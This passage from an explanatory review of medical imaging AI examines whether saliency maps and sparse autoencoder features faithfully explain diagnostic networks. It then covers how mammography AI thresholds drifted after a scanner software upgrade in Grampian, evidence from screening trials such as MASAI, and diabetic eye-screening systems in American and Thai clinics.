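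The tests used photographs of everyday objects, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, but the maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly did. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies that result by the Grad-CAM map to get finer detail.

The result for integrated gradients was mixed. The outline of a bird was still visible in the map with most of a network randomised, because the method multiplies gradients by the image's pixel values. But the pattern of positive and negative contributions lost all relation to the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

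In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks could only guess on new images, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the strokes of a digit, which looks like a sensible explanation. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which marks outlines in a picture without using a network. Its output closely resembled some of the heat maps. On a chest film, the ribs, the heart border and any tubes all have sharp edges, so a map of edges alone would seem to reflect knowledge of anatomy.

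The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes passing the randomisation test as a necessary condition. Passing proves little, because a method that turned the weights into a meaningless scatter of dots would also pass.

### Does the map find the disease?

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, applied the test to chest X-rays and added three more tests. They compared eight heat-map methods on 10,675 X-rays from a pneumothorax collection and 14,863 from a pneumonia collection.

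They first checked whether the coloured pixels fell inside the area marked as diseased. Their measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, combines the share of coloured pixels that are inside the marked area with the share of the marked area that is coloured. A perfect map scores 1. They compared the heat maps with the output of a network trained specifically to mark the disease, and with an "average" map, which was made by averaging the marked areas from earlier films and was the same for every patient.

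| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst heat map (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of earlier marked areas | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best heat map (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to mark the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI, which colours whole regions of the image, beat the average map. The average map takes no account of the individual patient, yet it would have shown a doctor where the disease was as well as or better than the other seven methods. XRAI also failed the randomised-weights test in both collections, so its accuracy may come more from how it divides up the image than from what the network learned. For two of the smoothed methods, maps from networks with random weights located pneumonia better than maps from trained networks.

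The randomisation results differed from the earlier ones. Guided backpropagation passed in both X-ray collections, although Adebayo and colleagues had found it almost unaffected by random weights. The gradient map failed on pneumothorax and passed on pneumonia. Part of the reason is probably the pass mark. Arun and colleagues passed a method if randomising the network changed the map more than switching to another patient's film did. That standard is reasonable, but it makes a pass specific to the data and threshold used.

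The last two tests compared maps from separately trained networks. On pneumothorax films, maps from two networks of the same design had a similarity of 0.18 to 0.64, depending on the method, where 1 means identical. Two networks trained to mark the disease reached 0.98. Maps from networks of different designs were usually less alike than maps from networks of the same design. These results are weaker evidence against heat maps, because two equally accurate networks can rely on different features, and faithful maps of them should then differ. Arun and colleagues acknowledged that the explanations need not agree.

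A similar doubt applies to the location test. If a network relies on a chest drain, a faithful heat map will colour the drain and get a low score, because much of the drain lies outside the marked area. Arun and colleagues listed this among the limitations of their study. The test cannot show whether a low score comes from a bad map or from a network that uses shortcuts.

Saporta, Gui and colleagues measured saliency methods against radiologists in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022). They tested seven methods on ten conditions that doctors commonly diagnose on X-rays, according to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*. All seven located the conditions less well than radiologists did, Ridley reported in *Solving the 'black box'*. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind radiologists on small abnormalities and those with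 complicated shapes.

Grad-CAM's coarse grid helps explain this. If a film 36 cm wide is shrunk to 224 pixels, each of the 7 × 7 cells covers 1,024 pixels, a square about 5 cm across on the film. A nodule 16 mm across covers about 100 pixels. Even if the map highlights only the right cell, the overlap between the map and the nodule is only about 10% of their combined area. A pneumonia that fills several cells can score much higher.

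Saporta and colleagues also found that Grad-CAM located abnormalities better when the network was more confident. The maps therefore tend to be least accurate for uncertain cases, where a doctor would most want help.

### Can a heat map justify one decision?

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner (who had led the chest-drain study) and Beam argued that current methods cannot do what hospitals want from them, which is to help a doctor decide whether to believe the result for an individual patient. A heat map marks a region that usually contains several things, some relevant and some not. The doctor has to guess which of them the network used, and is likely to assume it was the sign a doctor would have looked for. The map may also be wrong, and a doctor with one X-ray and one map has no way to check. They concluded that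 hospitals should rely on thorough testing of the model instead of on explanations of its individual answers. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* gives a similar warning about rules that would require an explanation, since a black box's explanation would in practice be produced after the fact.

This is close to London's view and has the same weakness, since tests on held-out patients missed both the asthma pattern and the drain shortcut. Heat maps can help people look for such faults. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report of a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using explanations to audit systems and catch their flaws.

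Heat maps are much more useful to a developer than to a doctor because the developer can look at many films. Suppose 9% of a network's heat maps highlight an artefact, as in the *PulmoX-Net* review. A doctor with one patient will probably see nothing wrong, but a developer who looks at 30 maps has a 94% chance of seeing at least one that does. The developer can then test the suspicion by editing films, as the researchers did with the markers on COVID-19 films. A false alarm wastes only an afternoon. The maps can be imprecise for this purpose, but they still have to depend on the network, so a method whose maps barely change when the network's weights are randomised is no use to developers either.

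In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) go further and defend explanation methods in health care generally, while acknowledging experts' doubts about the methods' reliability. Experiments with doctors can show whether the methods help in clinical practice.

### What clinicians do with explanations

The most direct experiment is a randomised study that Jabbour and colleagues published in JAMA in 2023. They asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease in patients with acute respiratory failure, using written case descriptions and chest X-rays. The clinicians saw predictions from both sound and deliberately biased models, and about half, chosen at random, also saw heat maps. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in every patient aged 80 or over, and its heat maps highlighted parts of the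 X-ray unrelated to pneumonia.

| What clinicians saw | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| No model | 73.0% |
| Sound model | 75.9% |
| Sound model with heat map | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% |
| Biased model with heat map | 63.9% |

The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy far more than the sound ones raised it. If heat maps protected against bad advice, they should have brought accuracy with a biased model back to about 73%. They raised it by about two percentage points, which could easily be chance. On these figures, a model with heat maps stops helping once it is biased for about a third of patients, compared with a fifth without heat maps. The clinicians were answering an online survey and could not examine anyone, so they may have relied on the model more than they would on a ward.

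*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review of studies with users, rated only eight of them (16%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans, first unaided, then with a model's prediction, and then with a heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heat map. The gain after adding the heat map was about seven correct answers out of 875 and was not statistically significant. The neurosurgeons were also seeing each scan for the third time, which might have helped by itself. Arun and colleagues cite an earlier study of eye screening that also found no benefit from adding heat maps to the prediction.

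In another of the eight studies, 97 surveyed clinicians gave Grad-CAM high marks for trust and clarity. In a study that Arun and colleagues cite, eye specialists gave high ratings to guided backpropagation, the method whose output had barely changed when its network was randomised. Clinicians' trust is therefore a poor measure of an explanation's quality, and that trust can do harm if it makes a doctor slower to reject a wrong answer.

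Some studies have found larger benefits. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists improved from 96.7% to 99.9% on 912 CT images when they saw Grad-CAM maps, and read about 25% faster. But they had already read every image without the maps, and the study did not test them with the model's prediction alone. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit too, but the researchers included only cases where the model's advice was correct. Any feature that makes doctors follow the advice more often will look helpful in such a study. To measure over-reliance, researchers have to include wrong advice, as Jabbour and colleagues did.

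### Networks that predict named concepts

A heat map marks a location without identifying what the network responded to there, so some researchers build named features into the network. *MedicalPatchNet* only partly addresses the problem. It divides a chest X-ray into patches, classifies each one separately and combines the results, so its map shows each patch's actual contribution without a separate explanation method. The map still does not show what the network responded to inside a patch.

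A concept bottleneck model does name it. The network first predicts a fixed list of concepts, such as a visible lung edge or a flattened diaphragm, and a second, usually simple, model calculates the diagnosis from those concepts alone:

$$x \;\longrightarrow\; (c_1, \dots, c_n) \;\longrightarrow\; y$$

A doctor who sees that the model has wrongly marked "lung edge visible" can change that entry and get a corrected diagnosis. The second stage can be as readable as the additive pneumonia model. But the first stage is still an ordinary image network, which may have learned to report a lung edge whenever it detects a drain. The design also requires experts to label the concepts in the training images, and the diagnosis cannot use anything missing from the list.

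Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV, leaves the original network as it is. A researcher collects images with and without a concept, such as drains, and finds the direction *v* in a hidden layer that best separates them. The program then checks whether the diagnosis score rises when the layer's activity *h* moves a little in that direction:

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial h}\cdot v > 0$$

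If this holds for most pneumothorax films, the network probably treats drains as evidence of pneumothorax. The researcher has to think of drains first, as when editing films by hand.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a way to find concepts without listing them in advance. Single hidden units rarely stand for one concept, partly because a network can store more concepts than it has units. The autoencoder is a second, small network trained on the activity of one layer of the first. It rewrites that activity, *h*, as a longer list of features, *f*, and then rebuilds the activity from the list:

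$$f = \sigma(Wh + b), \qquad \hat{h} = Df + d$$

Training makes the rebuilt activity as close as possible to the original, while the step σ sets all but a few features to zero. Each feature corresponds to one column of *D*, a direction in the layer. Researchers hope that each direction will mean one thing that a person can name.

In an invented example, a layer has two units. Air in the chest pushes their activity in the direction (1, 0), a pacemaker in the direction (0, 1), and a drain in the direction (0.6, 0.8). On one film the activity is (3, 4). The autoencoder can rebuild this as 5 units of drain, or as 3 of air and 4 of pacemaker. Both are exact, but a sparse autoencoder is trained to use few features, so it favors the first, which uses only one. That is usually a good guess, since most films show only a few of the many things a network can detect, but it would be wrong for a patient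 who had air in the chest and a pacemaker.

According to *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), explanations should be readable, testable in controlled experiments and precise enough to be used to change the model's behaviour. Work on medical models has met these requirements unevenly.

Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, studied MAIRA-2, a model that writes reports on chest X-rays. They rewrote the 4,096 numbers in a middle layer as 16,384 features. GPT-4o, a language model, described each feature from 50 examples, and a language model then used the description to predict whether the feature would be active in 200 others. Only 288 features (1.8%) scored above 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and 46% scored below 0.5, the level of guessing. One of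 the highest-scoring descriptions was "Descriptions of findings related to chest tube placement or removal", at 0.96. No radiologist checked the descriptions. GPT-4o also saw only text, because the researchers doubted its ability to read X-rays, so a good score means a description fits the wording of the reports but not necessarily the image.

The researchers then tested whether the features controlled what the model wrote. They strengthened one feature at a time, had the model write 7,906 reports and used a language model to judge the changes. Even the best feature changed the intended content and nothing else in only 11.3% of reports. A feature named for notifying doctors by telephone altered unrelated content in more than half of reports, and in one example it added a collapsed lung to the report. The names described when a feature was active much better than they described the effect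 of strengthening it.

Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, studied two image models, BiomedParse and DINOv3, using 909,873 CT and MRI images. Their main result is that ten features recover up to 87.8% of BiomedParse's performance at recognising anatomy, measured by AUC. The full model's AUC was 0.907, so the ten features gave about 0.80. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and the ten features account for about 73% of the full model's improvement over that. For DINOv3, the figure is about 61%.

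The researchers also trained autoencoders on a BiomedParse network with random weights. Some reconstructed the network's activity nearly as well as the autoencoders for the trained network did, but their features were of little use for recognising anatomy, with AUCs of 0.61 to 0.65. Accurate reconstruction is therefore no evidence that the features are meaningful, just as a heat map can look plausible without depending on the network.

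MedGemma, an AI model, gave names to the 100 features in each network that looked most specific. A second copy then picked the right name from five options for 83 of DINOv3's features and 70 of BiomedParse's. Guessing would get about 20 right. Two copies of one model may make the same mistakes, and Wesp and colleagues call expert evaluation a key next step. The images showed normal anatomy, so the names cover body parts and scan types but not diseases.

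The strongest results come from pathology. *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis, 2026) describes a system that grades prostate cancer from tissue images. Pathologists assign tumour areas to Gleason patterns 3, 4 and 5 according to how far the glands have lost their normal structure. The system's autoencoder has 2,048 features, and the researchers linked 69 of them to six tissue structures that pathologists had outlined, with three pathologists for each sample. People therefore supplied the names, and the researchers could check them against outlines not used in training.

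The grading network uses all 2,048 features, so unlike a concept bottleneck, it is not limited to the named ones. To measure how much it relied on the named features, the researchers set them to zero and counted how many areas the network still assigned to each pattern.

| Pattern | Named features removed | Change in areas assigned to the pattern | Change after removing random unnamed features |
|---|---|---|---|
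| 3 | 16 | −98% | −10% to +11% |
| 4 | 34 | −49% | −8% to +12% |
| 5 | 20 | −90% | −15% to +31% |

Removing random features serves as a control, because a code with any features missing is itself an out-of-range input, and the network might have stopped recognising tumours whichever features were removed. The comparison mostly rules this out, since it matched the random features to the named ones in number and in how often they were active. However, the named features may have had larger values when active, which would exaggerate their effect.

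For pattern 4, half of the network's decisions stayed the same without any of the named evidence, so the maps for those areas would give a pathologist an incomplete explanation. Some of the names were also doubtful. Of the five features named for comedonecrosis (dead tissue inside a tumour gland), only one was more closely associated with it than with any other structure.

The readable version was almost as accurate as the same network using the original activity. Its overlap with the reference grading was 0.728, compared with 0.742, and it did better on patterns 4 and 5 at an outside hospital. No pathologist has yet graded using the maps, so there is no evidence on whether the maps would help pathologists catch the system's mistakes or make those mistakes more persuasive.

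The named features also gave little protection against a change of scanner. On slides from one scanner, the system's agreement with two pathologists was 0.80 and 0.75, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On the same biopsies from another manufacturer's scanner, it fell to 0.66 and 0.63. The autoencoder's reconstruction error, which would ideally rise for unfamiliar images, barely changed, from 0.26 on the first scanner to 0.25 on the second. The share of tumour activity carried by the named features did fall, from 38% to 31%, so a hospital that tracked this figure might have noticed that something had changed.

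## A breast-screening network after a mammography software upgrade

In Scotland, a software update to mammography machines roughly tripled the share of women that a breast-screening network would have recalled for further tests, while the human readers' recall rate hardly changed. Hospital staff can easily overlook such an update, but they know when they have bought a scanner from another manufacturer, which is the kind of change that made the prostate-grading system less accurate.

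### The upgrade in Grampian

Researchers in Aberdeen reported this in 2023, using mammograms taken in the Grampian region between April 2016 and March 2019. The National Health Service (NHS) invites women aged about 50 to 70 for screening every three years and takes two X-ray views of each breast. Two people read the images, and if they disagree, a third decides. Of the 55,916 screens in the study, 2,774 (5.0%) led to a recall, and the programme found 450 cancers.

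The network was Mia, a commercial product of Kheiron Medical Technologies. It gives each woman a score between 0 and 1 and recommends recall if the score reaches a fixed threshold, which the company had set at 0.1117. The researchers ran it on stored images, so it affected nobody's care. Its scores separated women with cancer from those without it well, with an AUC of 0.95, and it flagged 438 of the 450 cancers. But it would have recalled 47.7% of the women, whereas the UK standard is below 9%.

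The company had trained and tested Mia on machines from four manufacturers, and *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (2023) covered 275,900 mammograms. But nobody had evaluated Mia on the Hologic Selenia Dimensions, the machine Grampian used.

The researchers gave the company a set of local screens, from which it calculated a new threshold of 0.2938. At this threshold, the monthly recall rate jumped on four of the five machines, on different dates. Each jump coincided with an upgrade of that machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8, while the network stayed the same.

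| | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Network's monthly recall rate | 8.3–13.2% | 23.8–38.6% |
| First reader's monthly recall rate | 3.8–6.9% | 2.5–7.9% |
| First reader's sensitivity | 85.4% | 87.9% |
| First reader's specificity | 95.1% | 95.6% |

The staggered dates are good evidence that the upgrade caused the jumps, because a change in the women attending would probably have affected all the machines at once. But the upgrade accounts for only part of the original 47.7%, because only 10,256 of the screens came after it. Even if the network recalled all of those women, it must also have recalled at least 36% of the women screened earlier, so the company's threshold was already far too low for this model of machine before the upgrade.

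### How image processing moves the scores

A mammography machine's software adjusts contrast and sharpens edges before anyone sees the image. Neural networks learn from these processed images, and Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) warn in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* that the networks may work less well on images processed differently. They audited British machines for differences in processing settings.

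An invented hidden unit shows how a small change in processing can have a large effect. Suppose the unit responds to small bright spots, which may be specks of calcium and an early sign of cancer. If *c* is the difference in brightness between a spot and its surroundings, the unit outputs

$$h = \max(0,\; c - 15)$$

With the old software, the unit outputs 5 for a spot with *c* = 20. The new software raises contrast by 25%, so *c* becomes 25 and the output doubles to 10. A fainter, harmless spot with *c* = 14 used to produce an output of 0 and now produces 2.5. Healthy breasts also contain spots, strands and blood vessels, so almost every woman's score can rise, even though a radiologist may see only a slightly crisper picture.

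The Scottish researchers did not establish which change in version 1.8 was responsible. They noted only that the update included several enhancements that might affect the images.

Suppose an upgrade adds 1 to every woman's total before the sigmoid turns it into a score, and the clinic recalls women who score at least 0.30. These figures are invented too.

| Woman | Cancer | Score, old software | Recalled | Score, new software | Recalled |
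|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | 0.05 | no | 0.12 | no |
| B | no | 0.12 | no | 0.27 | no |
| C | yes | 0.18 | no | 0.38 | yes |
| D | no | 0.23 | no | 0.45 | yes |
| E | no | 0.38 | yes | 0.62 | yes |
| F | yes | 0.88 | yes | 0.95 | yes |

The women rank in the same order in both columns of scores, so the AUC is 0.75 before and after the upgrade. But the clinic now recalls four women instead of two. Raising the threshold to 0.54 restores the original decisions, including the one that missed woman C's cancer. In screening, a threshold that is too low mostly adds false alarms, because about 99% of the women are healthy.

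An upgrade that lowered the scores would be more dangerous, because the network would miss more cancers while the falling recall rate might look like an improvement.

The network's scores can stop fitting the threshold even when it is responding to real signs of cancer rather than to a shortcut like those in the chest X-ray networks.

The Scottish study did not report separate AUCs before and after the upgrade, and only 66 cancers came after it, so it cannot show how well the network still ranked mammograms afterward. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. They tested a Google network on 115,973 older mammograms from five British screening services, then ran it alongside normal care for 9,266 women at 12 London sites without showing its results to the mammogram readers.

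The AUC for each breast was 0.98 in both parts of the study. But with thresholds based on images from about 2016, the network recalled 11.3% of women at one London service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. Besides the change in machines, readers had become more cautious about recalling women, and the mix of patients varied from week to week. In the older data, though, the network had recalled 10.9% of women imaged on the Selenia Dimensions, the model used in Grampian, compared with 6.3% of those imaged on an older Hologic machine.

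### Resetting the threshold

In Grampian, the company calculated separate thresholds of 0.2712 before the software upgrade and 0.4319 after it. As odds, these are 0.37 and 0.76, which suggests that the upgrade roughly doubled the odds implied by scores near the threshold.

With the new thresholds, the network recalled 13.0% of the women in the test set and flagged 277 of 303 cancers. The first reader recalled 5.4% and found 261. The network would also have flagged 47 of 138 interval cancers, which are those diagnosed between screening rounds. It had become usable as an aid to readers, but it still recalled more than twice as many women as the first reader.

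For the repair, the company received 16,204 local screens, including those of 200 women with confirmed cancer, and later 35 more cancer cases to stabilise the threshold for the new software. A programme that finds about 150 cancers a year, as Grampian's does, needs about 16 months to collect 200, and it has to start again after an upgrade. The researchers expected many centres to struggle with this. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, the developer used 10,000 cases from each of two centres to set the threshold, and said it would do the same before any clinical use.

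A clinic can reset a threshold faster by aiming for a recall rate than by waiting to learn who had cancer. Kelly and colleagues did this after about two weeks, aiming to keep the network's recall rate no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. In the following weeks, the network's rate was 6.7% at one service and 10% at the other, while the first readers' rate was 4.7% at both, so only the first service met the target.

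Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), several of whom worked for Kheiron, automated a similar idea in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*. Their program compares the distribution of scores before and after a change and converts the new scores to the old scale. If 5% of women used to score above 0.30 and 5% now score above 0.54, it converts 0.54 to 0.30. It needs some images from after the change but no diagnoses.

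The method works best if the population of women being screened has not changed. If cancer becomes more common, scores should rise, and the program could wrongly lower them. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes using the same method to detect changes in how common a disease is. Someone therefore has to know whether a shift in scores came from the machines or the patients.

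A programme with several kinds of machine may need a separate threshold for each. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial network on 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three devices, using both a general threshold and one specific to each device. The network's performance varied considerably between devices.

If the network has become worse at ranking mammograms by how likely they are to show cancer, changing the threshold cannot fix the ranking. Kelly and colleagues expect threshold changes to deal with moderate shifts, but think large changes in imaging may require retraining the network.

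### Live use in Grampian

The Scottish programme then used a later version of Mia during routine screening. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (De Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 10,889 women screened between February and October 2023. Because of the earlier finding, the programme paused changes to the machines' hardware and software during the study. The company advised recalibrating again, but the team lacked the time and permissions, so it used thresholds derived from the earlier Grampian images. The machines were by then running version 1.10. At the main threshold the network flagged 14.6% of women, close to the earlier 13.0%, so the old thresholds still worked fairly well.

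Two people read every mammogram without seeing the output of the network, Mia. The network flagged 1,345 women whom they had decided not to recall. Senior readers reviewed these cases, recalled 55 of the women and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 that routine screening had found. They dismissed more than half of the other alarms because they saw no notable change from earlier mammograms, which the network did not use.

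De Vries and colleagues also simulated replacing the second reader whenever the network and the first reader agreed that a woman did not need recall. Combined with the extra review, this would have found 10.4% more cancers with almost the same number of recalls. It would have cut readings by 31% if one person reviewed each extra alarm, or by 19% if three did. The network could not process about a tenth of the examinations sent to it, so the gains across all the women would be smaller. Interval cancers in this group are not yet known.

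### The MASAI trial and other large studies

The strongest evidence that such networks help comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard reading in 2021 and 2022. The network, Transpara, scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. According to Lund University, the network also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists.

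The main results come from three publications. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review, reports recalls and false positives for the first 80,033 women. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, reports the number of cancers found at screening. The remaining figures come from the trial's final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026).

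| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. Interval cancers were the trial's main outcome because they include cancers that the readers missed. Their rate was 12% lower with AI, but the margin of error ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. There were roughly 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, and chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 13. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the trial showed that AI-supported reading was not much worse on this measure, but not that it was better. The news site ecancer nevertheless reported that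 AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%.

The increase in sensitivity is better supported, but it comes mainly from finding more cancers at screening. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by 0.2 per 1,000. Many of the extra cancers might otherwise have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. The expert position paper argues that finding them was a real benefit because most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Finding such cancers early is a purpose of screening, but doctors cannot tell from size and type which of them would have become dangerous.

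*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes PRAIM, a study of 463,094 women at 12 German sites. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. They chose when to use it, so the groups may have differed in other ways. De Vries and colleagues cite a Danish region where detection rose by 1 per 1,000 after AI entered routine use, while recalls fell by a fifth and reading workload by a third. In *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results*, a simulation on 306,839 British mammograms, an AI second reader cut the workload by 38% to 44% without doing significantly worse on any measure.

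### Applying a trial's results to other machines

These studies used several networks in different countries, and most found more cancers with less reading. That is good evidence that a well-adjusted network can help readers in a new programme, but it doesn't show that a particular threshold will suit the programme's machines. Random assignment in MASAI made the two groups of women comparable, but the trial used machines in Sweden, which may differ from those in Aberdeen.

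The network may also have changed since the trial. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that, on Norwegian mammograms, version 1.7 gave its highest score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening and version 2.1 to 93.5%. Version 2.1 appears to be an improvement, but a programme using it with MASAI's reading rule would send a different set of mammograms to two readers.

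The harm from a shift in scores depends on how the clinic uses them. Under MASAI's rule, a rise in scores would send more examinations to two radiologists and reduce the time saved, while a fall would leave more cancers to be read by only one radiologist. In a clinic where the network replaces the second reader, a rise like Grampian's would give the person who settles disagreements more cases than they could handle.

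A programme can test for this by running the network silently on its own images before relying on it, and again after every upgrade. In the University of Aberdeen's *Grampian team pioneers breast screening Artificial Intelligence*, de Vries said that AI tools must be tested first and tuned to local conditions. Google's *How AI can improve breast cancer detection in the UK* similarly says that its own network is not "plug-and-play". Regulators can help by approving a plan for such adjustments in advance.

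Grampian screened about 360 women a week. At a recall rate of 13%, the network would flag about 47 of them, and a jump to 140 would be obvious within days. A loss of sensitivity would take much longer to detect, because screening finds cancer in only about three of those 360 women, and the cancers it misses may not appear for years.

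## Eye-screening networks in everyday clinics

Some networks that screen for diabetic eye disease give a result without any human reader, whereas in Aberdeen two people read every mammogram whatever the network recommended. In diabetic retinopathy, high blood sugar gradually damages the small vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The damage shows on a photograph as tiny bulges in the vessel walls (microaneurysms), small bleeds and fatty deposits (exudates). Doctors grade it as mild, moderate, severe or, when fragile new vessels have grown, proliferative. Patients can also develop macular oedema, in which fluid swells the macula, the centre of the retina. Screening programmes refer patients with moderate or worse retinopathy, or with macular oedema, because they need closer follow-up.

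### From laboratory to clinic

In *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016) trained a Google system on 128,175 retinal photographs from the United States and India. A panel of 54 eye doctors and senior trainees graded each photograph three to seven times. The system averaged the outputs of ten networks, each with 22 million weights. It gave separate probabilities for moderate or worse retinopathy, for macular oedema and for whether the photograph was good enough to grade.

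The AUC was 0.991 on new American photographs and 0.990 on photographs from three French hospitals that had supplied no training data. At the screening threshold the researchers had chosen using the development images, sensitivity was 97.5% in the American set and 96.1% in the French one, and specificity was 93.4% and 93.9%. This threshold worked far better on new images than Mia's original threshold had in Grampian.

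The researchers had given the system only images and grades, without defining a microaneurysm or an exudate. They acknowledged that they did not know which features it used. The case for the system therefore rested on testing, a justification London would accept.

The main test also left out 1,158 of the American photographs, about 12%, because the eye doctors did not consider them fully gradable. In a second analysis, Gulshan and colleagues counted them as photographs the system should flag. Sensitivity hardly changed, at 96.7%, but specificity fell from 93.4% to 84.0%, so the false-alarm rate more than doubled.

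Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested another system, IDx-DR, on 900 people with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at ten American primary-care practices. Practice staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. The manufacturer paid for the trial, but an outside firm locked the software beforehand and held the results until the end. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first device in any field of medicine to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review, the device's result is used to select patients for referral, and the manufacturer accepts contractual liability for it in place of the clinician.

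IDx-DR is easier to interpret than Google's system. It has separate detectors for microaneurysms, bleeds and exudates, and a second algorithm combines their outputs, much as in a concept bottleneck model.

Among the patients whose results could be fully analysed, 198 had more than mild disease, and IDx-DR flagged 173 of them. It cleared 556 of the other 621. After correction for the trial's recruitment of high-risk patients, the official figures were a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% in the laboratory. Part of the drop came from a harder test, in which the reference readers used a second set of pictures taken by expert photographers. These covered more than twice as much of the retina, so the readers could see disease outside the device's photographs. In Gulshan's study, the eye doctors had graded the same photographs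 as the network.

### The image-quality gate

Before IDx-DR looks for disease, another algorithm checks whether the photographs show the right part of the retina and have adequate focus, colour and exposure. If they fail, the operator can try up to three times, then widen the pupils with drops and try up to three times more. In the trial, 65% of patients needed only one set of photographs and 24% needed the drops. The device still gave no result for 33 of 852 patients, or 4%.

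An image-quality gate like this is the simplest form of abstention. It checks only the quality of the photograph, unlike the statistical detectors of unfamiliar inputs tried on skin images. If it rejects a photograph, the operator can take a better one.

Ten of the 33 refused patients had more than mild disease. The device's accuracy depends on how one counts them:

| What happens to refused patients | Sensitivity | Specificity |
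|---|---|---|
| The study leaves them out | 173/198 = 87% | 556/621 = 90% |
| All go to a specialist | 183/208 = 88% | 556/644 = 86% |
| None gets any further examination | 173/208 = 83% | 579/644 = 90% |

The differences are small because the device refused so few people. Suppose instead that a network finds 90% of the disease in gradable photographs and refuses 20% of patients. If disease is equally common among the refused patients and all of them are lost, the network finds 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, of the disease. More generally, if the network has a sensitivity *s*, refuses a share *r* of patients, and a share *a* of those later have an examination that detects any disease, then

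$$\text{share of disease found} = s(1-r) + ar$$

The programme finds 92% of the disease if every refused patient is examined, and 82% if half of them are. A study that leaves out refused patients reports 90% either way.

The gate can also do more harm than good. Suppose the network would catch 60% of the disease in poor photographs if it read them. Without a gate, it would find 84% of all the disease, 72% from good photographs and 12% from poor ones. The gate improves on this only if more than 60% of the refused patients get an examination. If disease is twice as common among refused patients, they account for a third of all the disease, and the share found falls to 60% if none of them is examined.

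### Thai clinics

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand that used Google's system. The nurses had previously emailed photographs to an eye specialist, often in batches covering several weeks, and usually waited another week or two for an answer. The network could give a result while the patient was still there.

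But the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. According to MIT Technology Review's report on the study, the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Staff told patients whose images were rejected to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone without a car or time off work. The nurses were frustrated, especially when they thought a rejected photograph showed a healthy eye, and sometimes spent time retaking or editing it. Slow internet connections added to the delays, because the system had to upload every image. One nurse told Beede and colleagues that her clinic had screened only ten patients in its first two hours.

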